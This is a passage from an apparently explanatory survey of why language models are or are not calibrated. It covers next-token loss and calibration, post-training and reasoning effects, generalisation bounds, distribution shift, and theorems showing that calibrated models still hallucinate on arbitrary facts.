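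They call this condition local loss optimality and also prove an approximate version. For the squared loss, the square of a smoothed calibration error is at most the largest reduction in loss that a smooth relabelling could achieve. If no such relabelling reduces the loss by more than 0.0001, the smoothed calibration error is at most 0.01.

Large neural networks are often calibrated, possibly because they can learn to correct their own scores. Such corrections take only a few more layers of computation, so training that continues until no easy improvement remains should already have made the useful ones. Logistic regression cannot do this because it cannot change the shape of its curve. The argument assumes that training finds the easy improvements, which is a heuristic and has not been proven.

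*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial proof. It concerns calibration on every group of cases that a network with k nodes could pick out. For all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes, a network whose squared loss is within ε of the best for its size has a calibration error of at most √(α + ε) on those groups, weighted by group size. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, at most 10,200 sizes are exceptions, and a network with the lowest loss for its size has an error of at most 0.1. This is because attaching about k nodes to a network with a larger error would lower its loss by more than α, and the best achievable loss, which lies between 0 and 1, can drop by that much at only a limited number of sizes. The paper stresses that the theorem does not show that the usual training algorithms find such networks.

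Researchers can also directly measure how much correcting a base model's probabilities would lower its loss. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) did this for 45 base models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted corrections that used only the model's predicted probabilities, not the text, and measured the log loss on held-out texts. The simplest correction, which changes the probability of the most likely token and rescales the rest, lowered the loss by at most 0.044%. More flexible corrections lowered it by less than 0.34%.

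These small savings do not prove that the models are perfectly calibrated because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, a better correction might save more. Small calibration errors also add little to log loss. In the two-outcome example, the error accounts for 3.2% of the loss when a probability is ten points too high, but only 0.28% when it is three points too high.

### From tokens to meanings

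The argument so far explains why next-token probabilities should be calibrated. That is enough for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but not for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and next-token training never compares answers by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers an explanation of how calibration could still extend to meanings.

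They start with a collapsing function B, which takes a question x and a complete reply z and returns a class. For a question about the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" would fall into one class and "Toronto" into another. The model's probability for class k is the total probability of all the replies in it:

π(k) = Σ P(z | x), summed over all replies z with B(x, z) = k

The confidence score is the probability of the most likely class, and the answer counts as right if that class matches the reference answer. The model is calibrated in this sense if its confidence scores match its accuracy. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible replies, so the researchers sample replies and use the agreement score of the most common answer as an estimate.

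The next adjustment is similar to the relabelling above. For each question, it multiplies the probability of every reply in the top class by a factor f that depends only on the confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its log loss. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. A factor of 0.643 lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question, the same amount as in the two-outcome example.

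A language model writes one token at a time, however, so it would have to spread this adjustment over the tokens of the reply. The rule for doing so is

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 + (f − 1) × g)

where g is the chance that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. Take the question about Canada, with 70% on Ottawa and 30% on Toronto, and suppose that the reply can begin in three ways.

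| First token | g | Multiplier | Multiplier after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ottawa" | 1 | 0.643 | 0.857 |
| "Toronto" | 0 | 1 | 1.333 |
| "The" | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1 |

"Ottawa" becomes less likely and "Toronto" more likely. "The" keeps its old probability because it leaves the answer open, and the correction comes later in the sentence.

To apply the rule, the model needs to compute f and g as it writes. The factor f depends on the model's confidence before the first token, so the model must predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it does not need to know which answer is right. Predicting this distribution seems easy for a question about a capital city, but much harder for a mathematics problem whose result emerges only after several steps of working.

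The full explanation is a chain of three steps, and only the last has a complete proof.

| Step | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| If a model can easily predict its own distribution of answers, the adjustments are easy to learn. | Conjectured | A proof that a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities from f and g. It does not show that training would find the circuit. |
| If an adjustment is easy to learn and would lower the loss, training has already made it. | Conjectured | The partial theorem about networks with nearly the lowest loss for their size. |
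| If no adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated, and the reverse. | Proved | Holds for any way of grouping replies, and in an approximate form for models that are nearly calibrated. |

Related theory makes it more plausible that a loss on single tokens can shape whole replies. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising next-token loss in recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one used in today's language models, leads to models whose output over many tokens is statistically indistinguishable from the training text. The evidence for the conjectured steps is still mainly experimental.

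### Tests of the explanation

The explanation predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training with a loss that is not a proper scoring rule, or when the model reasons step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

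The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and facts chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Every prompt included five worked examples, which showed the answer as a single word or phrase, as a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1. They extracted the final answers with simple text rules or another language model, and also used that model to judge whether differently worded factual answers meant the same thing. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

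Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, had found that calibration improves with size, but it measured confidence by the probabilities of single tokens instead of agreement among complete answers.

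Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. The clearest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised training on examples of good replies, and the supervised version after direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised training uses the same log loss as next-token training, but DPO does not minimise a proper scoring rule. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was clearly miscalibrated. This supports the explanation more strongly than comparisons between unrelated models, because the three versions share the same origin. It also suggests that learning to follow instructions does not by itself damage calibration.

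Multiple-choice tests had already shown the same contrast. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured ECE from the probabilities of the answer letters for six newer open models. ECE ranged from 0.040 to 0.103 for the base models and from 0.109 to 0.421 for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format.

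Post-training does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions on sorting requests by what the user wants. Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085 after post-training. The score was the probability of the label's exact text, which depends on the label's length, so these results do not directly test calibration by meaning. They do show that the effect of post-training depends on the model, the task and the score.

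Step-by-step reasoning made base models much worse calibrated on mathematics. For the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the calibration error on competition problems was between 0.017 and 0.031 for direct answers and between 0.202 and 0.230 with reasoning. The problems were the same in both cases, so mathematics as a subject cannot be the cause of the difference.

With reasoning, the base models were underconfident. Suppose 35 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer, for a confidence of 0.7, and the other 15 reach various wrong answers. If this happens on most questions, the most common answer is right nearly every time, so accuracy is close to 1. A detector that flags answers with confidence below 0.8 would flag all these correct answers.

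Reasoning can also improve calibration, depending on the score and the model. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied vision-language models and found that reasoning usually made token probabilities worse calibrated but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the ECE of agreement on mathematics questions with images fell from 0.521 to 0.268. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, post-trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on competition problems, with calibration errors of 0.490 to 0.507 when they answered in one sentence and 0.099 to 0.154 when they reasoned first. Reasoning therefore seems to harm calibration when agreement is already well calibrated, as in base models, but it can improve calibration when agreement is badly overconfident.

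### Predicting which settings are calibrated

The explanation depends on a model being able to predict its own distribution of answers. The reasoning experiments fit the explanation but do not measure this ability. Nakkiran and colleagues tested it with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They used all 15 combinations of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the three reply styles. For each question in the GSM8K training set, they sampled 50 replies from the original model and reduced each to its final answer. They then trained the additional weights to produce those answers directly from the question. In the reasoning setting, the adapted model had to predict the original model's final answer without writing out the working.

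They scored each adapted model by how far its predictions were from the best possible:

gap = log loss of the predictions − semantic entropy of the original model's answers

Subtracting the entropy removes the loss that even a perfect prediction of random answers would have. A gap of 0 therefore means that the adapted model predicts the distribution exactly. The original models with small gaps were also well calibrated. The large gaps and large calibration errors occurred in the reasoning settings and in the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The smallest model's result shows that the condition can fail without step-by-step reasoning.

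The test doesn't use the correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to predict whether a base model will be calibrated on unlabeled questions. The evidence is still limited, since all 15 combinations come from one model family and one dataset, and a third of them are reasoning settings, which could account for much of the correlation.

### Limits of the result

Both the theory and the experiments concern one score, the share of samples that give the most common answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead asked their six base models to state their confidence, ECE was between 0.173 and 0.521, much worse than for the same models' answer-letter probabilities. The theory also does not cover the less common answers, because calibrating the probability of every possible answer would take too many adjustments for a model to learn from a realistic amount of data.

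Calibration also holds only on average over a dataset, so confidence may still be too low in one subject and too high in another. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theory to several datasets at once, but the model must then be able to identify which dataset a question comes from. This was probably easy with their four datasets, but it may be harder when difficult questions look like easy ones.

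The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what people often write. Calibration on new questions also depends on the loss on new text, which training lowers only to the extent that the model generalises.

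## Generalisation bounds as an explanation of miscalibration

Next-token training tends to calibrate a model on its training text, but this calibration carries over to new text only as far as the model generalises. One proposed explanation of miscalibration is therefore that researchers poorly understand generalisation bounds, which are theorems about how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

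### What a generalisation bound guarantees

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) defines a generalisation bound as an upper limit on the true error that holds with high probability. The true error is the model's average error over all the cases that the source of the data could produce, so nobody can measure it directly.

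The simplest bound applies when training picks one model from a finite set H, using n independent training cases, and the error on each case lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where |H| is the number of models in the set and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The proof starts with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But training uses the data to choose a model, and the chosen model's training error may be low by chance. The proof therefore adds up this bound over all the models in H, which gives |H| × e^(−2nt²). Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is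 0.039 for one model fixed in advance and 0.070 for a choice among 1,000 models.

The bound depends on the number of possible models only through its logarithm, but for a large language model even the logarithm is very large. Seven billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, so there are 2^(112 billion) possible models and ln|H| is about 78 billion. If the data points are a billion documents, the added term is about 6.2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out no error rate, and researchers call it vacuous. With two trillion tokens as data points, the added term would be about 0.14. However, the proof requires independent cases, and tokens in a text depend heavily on the tokens before them.

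### Informative bounds for language models

Researchers have made the bounds informative mainly by basing them on a model's compressed size instead of its number of parameters. Before seeing the data, they give every possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and replace the term ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). If models with short descriptions get high weights, this term is roughly the number of bits in the compressed model times ln 2. A model that fits its training data and compresses well then has a small added term, however many parameters it had before compression.

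Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first informative bounds for language models this way. They treated each document as one data point and mainly measured log loss in bits per token. Log loss has no upper limit because a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. To cap it, they mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, every token then has a probability of at least α/V. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits.

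They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in a form that compresses to very few bits, and proved that its loss on new documents is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. They also proved that its top choice for the next token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time. Compression reduced the model's quality, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text, compared with 10.53 for the compressed model, but its bound was vacuous at 70.76 bits.

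*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using tokens as data points despite their dependence. It compares the loss on each actual token with the average loss over all the tokens the source might have produced after the same preceding text. This difference is zero on average, whatever the preceding text. Sums of such differences are called martingales, and they obey an inequality much like Hoeffding's even though the tokens are not independent.

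With 1.2 trillion tokens, much milder compression is enough for an informative bound. When the bound is on an error rate, the added term is only about 0.06 for a model with seven billion two-bit parameters. Bounds for publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, with parameters rounded to two bits, were informative without any change to the models' original training.

| Model | Data points | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
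|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heavily compressed in training | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, two bits per parameter | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two bits per parameter | Tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The token-level bounds are narrower than the document-level ones because they limit the loss only on new continuations of passages from the training text, not on new passages. Lotfi, Kuang and their co-authors answer that many passages have many plausible continuations, so a model cannot do well by memorising the one in its training text. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

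*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level approach by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term in its bound grows in proportion to the ratio of model size to data, whereas earlier bounds used the square root of that ratio, which is ten times larger when the ratio is 0.01. In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter, the bound adds about 1.8 nats per token to a training loss of about 2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), while uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats. For the open Pythia models, the bound improved as the models grew.

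Work in 2026 has extended informative bounds in several directions. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the roughly ten thousand features active inside a network instead of by its parameters. It gives a bound of 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. Bazinet and colleagues leave the model of interest untouched and train a simpler substitute that has a tight bound of its own. Whenever the original model is wrong, either the substitute is wrong too or the two disagree, so

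error of the original ≤ error of the substitute + rate of disagreement

If the substitute model's error is at most 8% and the two models disagree on at most 3% of cases, the original model is wrong on at most 11%. Estimating the disagreement requires only unlabelled data. One test case was a GPT-2 model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative.

Bounds now also cover reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, a common way to train reasoning models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) start from the open model Qwen3.5-4B, and their bound counts only the complexity of what the new training changes, not that of the starting model. They first train a teacher model without restrictions, then train a student model with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and round each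 of those numbers to one of five values. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The method needed at least 438,000 training problems in each area.

### How a generalisation gap produces overconfidence

A bound limits how large the gap could be. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, studied what an actual gap does to calibration. They began with an inequality that is true by arithmetic:

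test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration gap. In Carrell and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers trained with log loss, training ECE was almost always close to zero, even for networks that still made many mistakes on their training images. The calibration gap also stayed below the ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. If both findings hold, test ECE is at most about as large as the ordinary gap. Both are empirical, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither always holds.

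The main experiments used small synthetic images of cars and trucks. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images a hundred times, while others trained on new images throughout. One network trained on repeated images was well calibrated at first, with a test ECE below 0.05, although it misclassified more than 20% of test images. As training went on, its test error fell but its test ECE rose, until the two were nearly equal. Networks trained only on new images kept an ECE of about 0.05 or less over a wide range of error rates.

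Log loss explains the rise in expected calibration error (ECE). After a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more certain. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Training therefore keeps pushing probabilities towards 1, and the network becomes nearly as certain about new images. If it is wrong on 20% of them, its confidence approaches 1 while its accuracy stays at 0.8, so its ECE approaches 0.20. The network is then almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, which leaves a detector that relies on output probabilities with little information to separate the two.

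Some training methods provably limit such a gap, though ordinary training does not. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single training case has much influence on the model. For any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the model and one case, the expected average differs between training and new data by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. The paper also extends this result to calibration. The limit is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 but 0.46 for ε = 1, so the guarantee is useful only with very strict privacy.

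### Bounds on calibration error

Bounds on loss are far too loose to guarantee calibration. In the earlier two-outcome example, a probability ten percentage points too high raised the expected log loss by only 0.023 nats. The 1.8 nats in the typical case of Finzi and colleagues are nearly 80 times as large, so such a bound cannot rule out severe miscalibration.

A guarantee on accuracy is slightly more informative. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a model is at least 70% accurate on new questions, and its average confidence on them is 95%. Average confidence then exceeds accuracy by at most 25 percentage points. A developer can calculate this limit without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't show whether the model is calibrated at any particular confidence level.

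Other theorems bound calibration error directly. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, proposed a way to recalibrate image classifiers and proved a bound for a score tested on N labelled cases with J bins. With probability at least 1 − δ,

calibration error ≤ measured ECE + J × √(2 × (2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N)

With ten bins, 10,000 labelled cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.30, so a measured ECE of 0.03 gives an upper bound of about 0.33. The proof also mistakenly uses the largest of ten probabilities at one step instead of their sum, and correcting this raises the bound to about 0.40. Even with the uncorrected formula, reducing the added term to 0.03 would take a million labelled cases.

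Most of this looseness comes from the method of proof, which handles each bin separately and adds up the worst cases. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, treat all the bins together. For B bins of equal width and n test cases, they prove that the measured ECE differs from the calibration error of the same bins by at most √(2B ln 2 / n) on average, or 0.037 for ten bins and 10,000 cases. An inequality from their proof also guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the calibration error exceeds the measured ECE by at most about 0.045. For the measured ECE of 0.03, the calibration error is then at most about 0.075 instead of 0.33. Their theory covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right.

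Wide bins can still hide miscalibration, as the earlier example with a single bin showed. Futami and Fujisawa prove that the miscalibration hidden this way is at most (1 + L)/B for B bins of equal width, where L is an upper limit on how steeply accuracy changes with confidence. For L = 1 and ten bins this is 0.2, which would bring the full guarantee to about 0.27. Using more bins lowers this limit but leaves fewer cases in each bin. With the best choice of B, the total error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times as many labelled answers.

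These bounds apply to a finished score and fresh test cases. For calibration on the training data itself, Futami and Fujisawa add a term for how much the results reveal about which cases the model trained on. They applied a related bound to two image tasks where they reused the training data to recalibrate the classifier. The bound guaranteed errors of at most 0.144 and 0.087, while the measured errors were 0.006 and 0.020. The guarantees are informative, but they are about 25 and 4 times the measured values.

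*Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* (NeurIPS 2025) adapts the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of a class of models, to language models. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. One of the paper's new measures captures how well a language model can confidently classify solutions across types of problem, and another also requires the model's confidence to match its success rate. Both come with guarantees about how many cases a test needs.

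The paper applied the measures to eleven models with seven to eight billion parameters. Each model chose between two of its own solutions and stated its confidence. Models that scored higher on confident classification tended to be worse calibrated. This correlation fits the earlier finding that ranking and calibration can diverge, but it does not show that a generalisation gap caused the miscalibration.

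### Whether poor understanding of bounds causes miscalibration

Parts of the claim appear in separate papers. Zhu and colleagues call the generalisability of models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks "poorly understood". *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which derives bounds for automatically optimised prompts, describes meaningful bounds for large language models as notoriously difficult to obtain. Carrell and colleagues connect the generalisation gap to miscalibration. But none of these papers argues that researchers' limited understanding of generalisation causes models to be miscalibrated.

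*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) treats hallucinations as generalisation errors and bounds their rate on new inputs by the rate on a labelled sample plus a complexity term. However, Gumaan also writes that modern models can have almost no training error and still hallucinate on new inputs, and attributes this mainly to distribution shift or incomplete knowledge, not to generalisation in the usual statistical sense.

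The claim cannot be literally true. A bound is a statement about a model, so proving a better one changes none of the model's parameters and leaves its ECE the same. Better theory could at most help developers train the next model differently. The claim makes sense only as shorthand for a different claim, and there are three plausible candidates.

One claim is that theorists cannot guarantee calibration. This is largely true of guarantees based only on the training data. The bounds for language models limit loss or accuracy, and the direct bounds on calibration are for much smaller image classifiers. A useful guarantee is possible with fresh labelled answers, however, as the figure of 0.075 shows. In either case, the lack of a guarantee does not explain why a model is miscalibrated, because a model without one may be perfectly calibrated.

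A stronger version of the claim is that a real generalisation gap makes language models overconfident. The image experiments show that this can happen, but base models do not fit the pattern. Developers usually train them on each text only once or a few times, which is closer to Carrell and colleagues' networks that were always trained on new images. Finzi and colleagues note that the gap in such training tends to be extremely small compared with the rest of the loss. If a gap from pretraining caused chatbots' overconfidence, base models should already be overconfident, yet they are often well calibrated while their post-trained versions are not.

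Post-training could create its own generalisation gap, because it often uses far less data than pretraining and repeats it. Zhu and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well its gains generalise. In some studies reinforcement learning generalised poorly even within the same subject, while in another it generalised better than supervised training. But a model can be overconfident after post-training without a generalisation gap. Carrell and colleagues found training ECE near zero for networks trained with log loss, but reinforcement learning does not minimise log loss, so it can leave a model overconfident even on the questions it trained on.

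The comparison of Mistral-7B versions in the previous section is also evidence that the training objective causes miscalibration, since calibration was worse after DPO than after supervised training. A generalisation gap could still be the cause, because the two stages also used different data. A direct test would compare a post-trained model's calibration on its post-training questions with its calibration on new questions of the same kind. A generalisation gap should produce overconfidence only on the new questions, while the objective should produce it on both sets.

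In their 2024 token-level work, Lotfi and colleagues found worse bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the base versions, but this is not evidence that the chat versions have a larger generalisation gap or are miscalibrated. The bound is the sum of the measured loss and a complexity term that depends on the model's compressed size. A chat model with the same number of parameters and the same rounding as its base model has nearly the same compressed size, so the worse bounds must come mainly from a higher loss on ordinary web text, which is unsurprising after training on dialogue.

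The last version of the claim is that a model's confidence does not fall enough on questions its training did not prepare it for. This is close to Gumaan's view, and of the three versions it is the best candidate for a cause of confident errors. But it is not true of language models in general. Base models were well calibrated even on the hard questions of SimpleQA, so their agreement scores fell on many questions they could not answer. Whether the claim holds depends on whether the new questions differ from the training data in a way that the model's confidence does not reflect.

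### Why distribution shift lies outside the bounds

The proof of the simple bound assumes that training cases and new cases come from the same source with the same frequencies. Distribution shift violates this assumption. The theorem is still true, but it describes an average over cases the model no longer receives.

Suppose a model's training questions are 99% common and 1% rare. It answers 98% of the common questions and 40% of the rare ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 97.4%. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.974. On new questions with the same mix, its ECE is 0, and it need not have a generalisation gap. If half of its users' questions are rare, accuracy drops to 69%, confidence stays at 0.974, and ECE rises to 0.28. The model has not changed, and more training data with the original mix would not reveal the problem.

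A theorem can allow for shift by adding a term for the distance between the two mixes. For an error rate, this term is the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any set of questions. Here it is 0.49, because rare questions go from 1% to 50% of the mix. The error on the new mix is then at most 2.6% + 49%, or about 52%, while the actual error is 31%. The guarantee is valid but weak, and computing it requires knowing how the new questions differ from the old ones, which developers seldom know.

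Language models are especially prone to this problem. The token-level bounds concern continuations of passages from the training text, whereas a user's question is usually a new passage. The bounds also weight every token by how often it occurs in the training text, so a mistake about an obscure drug adds almost nothing to the average, though it may be all that matters to a doctor who asks about the drug. The earlier glare experiment in *Bigger or Cheaper?* shows a similar effect in practice.

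Shift does not always cause overconfidence. If the invented model gave its rare answers a confidence of 0.40 and its common answers 0.98, it would remain calibrated under any mix of the two. Calibration worsens when the model gives the same score to kinds of question with different accuracies and their proportions change, or when accuracy at a given score falls within one kind of question. In the first case, the model can have this weakness even if it is perfectly calibrated on the original data.

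Labelled answers from the new source make a guarantee possible again. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the model was chosen without using these answers, the complexity term disappears from the bound. The finite-class formula then applies to a single model, and with 1,000 labelled answers it shows, with 95% confidence, that the model's true error rate is at most 0.039 above the measured rate. This is an ordinary test on held-out data, and its guarantee holds only while the questions come from that source.

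## Why a calibrated model can still hallucinate

Even a base model trained on error-free text, with perfectly calibrated probabilities, would still make false statements about some subjects. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for facts that follow no pattern. For such facts, the share of false statements is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

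### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it to work out that 572 is smaller than 120,523, even if nobody has ever written that comparison down. Arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday or when someone was born, don't follow from a rule, so a model can know such a fact only if its training text contains it.

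The theorem covers arbitrary facts under idealised conditions. The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, each states at most one fact, and every statement in them is true. The model writes without a prompt. Far more statements are false than true, and all the statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. With probability at least 99%, then,

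hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by the number of documents n. F is the number of possible true statements, and H is the number of possible false ones. The last two terms are usually small. With a million documents and a million false statements for every true one, they are 0.007 and 0.0003.

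### Good-Turing estimation and the birthday example

Facts that appear only once in the training text help estimate how much it leaves out. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A document whose fact appears nowhere else in the training set is new compared with all the other documents. The share of such documents estimates how often the next document from the same source will contain a new fact.

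If a fact appears in each document with probability p, the probability that it is missing from the first n documents and appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Its expected contribution to the share of facts seen once is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The sums of these two quantities over all facts differ by at most 1/n.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. About 20% of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. If a model's output matches the distribution of such text, about 20% of its birthday statements will also concern these people, but its training text doesn't give their dates. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates, ignoring leap years, 364 of every 365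 of these statements will be false. That is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.95%, of all its birthday statements.

Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that memorises the training facts, guesses evenly among the rest, and hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once, so no general proof could set a minimum hallucination rate much higher than that share. More text does not necessarily lower the share, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection grows.

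### Two senses of calibration

In this theorem, calibration concerns how a model spreads probability over possible statements. The model is calibrated if, for every group of statements it generates with the same probability, their average frequency in the source equals that probability. The calibration of a confidence score instead compares the confidence in an answer with how often answers given that confidence are right.

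Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference. They have all memorized every birthday in the training text, but 20% of the questions they get are about birthdays that are not in it. The training text always gives a date and never "I don't know".

| Reply to a question about a missing birthday | False replies, all questions | Miscalibration over statements | Confidence in the guessed date | Accuracy of the guessed date |
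|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.95% | 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Always 1 January | 19.95% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.27% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | none | none |

The model that picks random dates hallucinates as often as the one that always picks 1 January, even though the first is calibrated in both senses and the second in neither. The model that abstains imitates the source poorly, because the source never abstains, but its confidence in the answers it does give is fully justified.

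Confusing the two senses of calibration leads to wrong conclusions about post-training. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, and describe the change as what their theory suggests, with fewer hallucinations but more miscalibration. They also note that the charts show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not over statements. The rise in GPT-4's ECE is therefore not evidence of the tradeoff between calibration and truthfulness that the theorem describes.

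### From generating text to judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to prompts, "I don't know" replies and other kinds of errors. It compares generating text with deciding whether a given text is valid, which is in some sense an easier task.

The test for this task draws half its texts from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. For every model,

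err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test texts that the model classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and of errors among all plausible texts.
- δ is the difference, ignoring its sign, between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to the same texts. It measures miscalibration, whereas δ in the previous section was the chance that a guarantee fails.

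The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. The test draws each error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Among rejected texts, the classifier's mistakes are the valid ones. The model's total probability for rejected texts is within δ of their true share. At most |V|/|E| of that total can fall on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

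For the random-date model, the lower bound on the error rate is close to the true rate. With prompts, the threshold is one divided by the number of wrong answers per question, or 1/364. The model gives each date for a missing birthday a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 0.10. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong replies is 2/364. With δ at 0, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19.45%, compared with a true rate of 19.95%.

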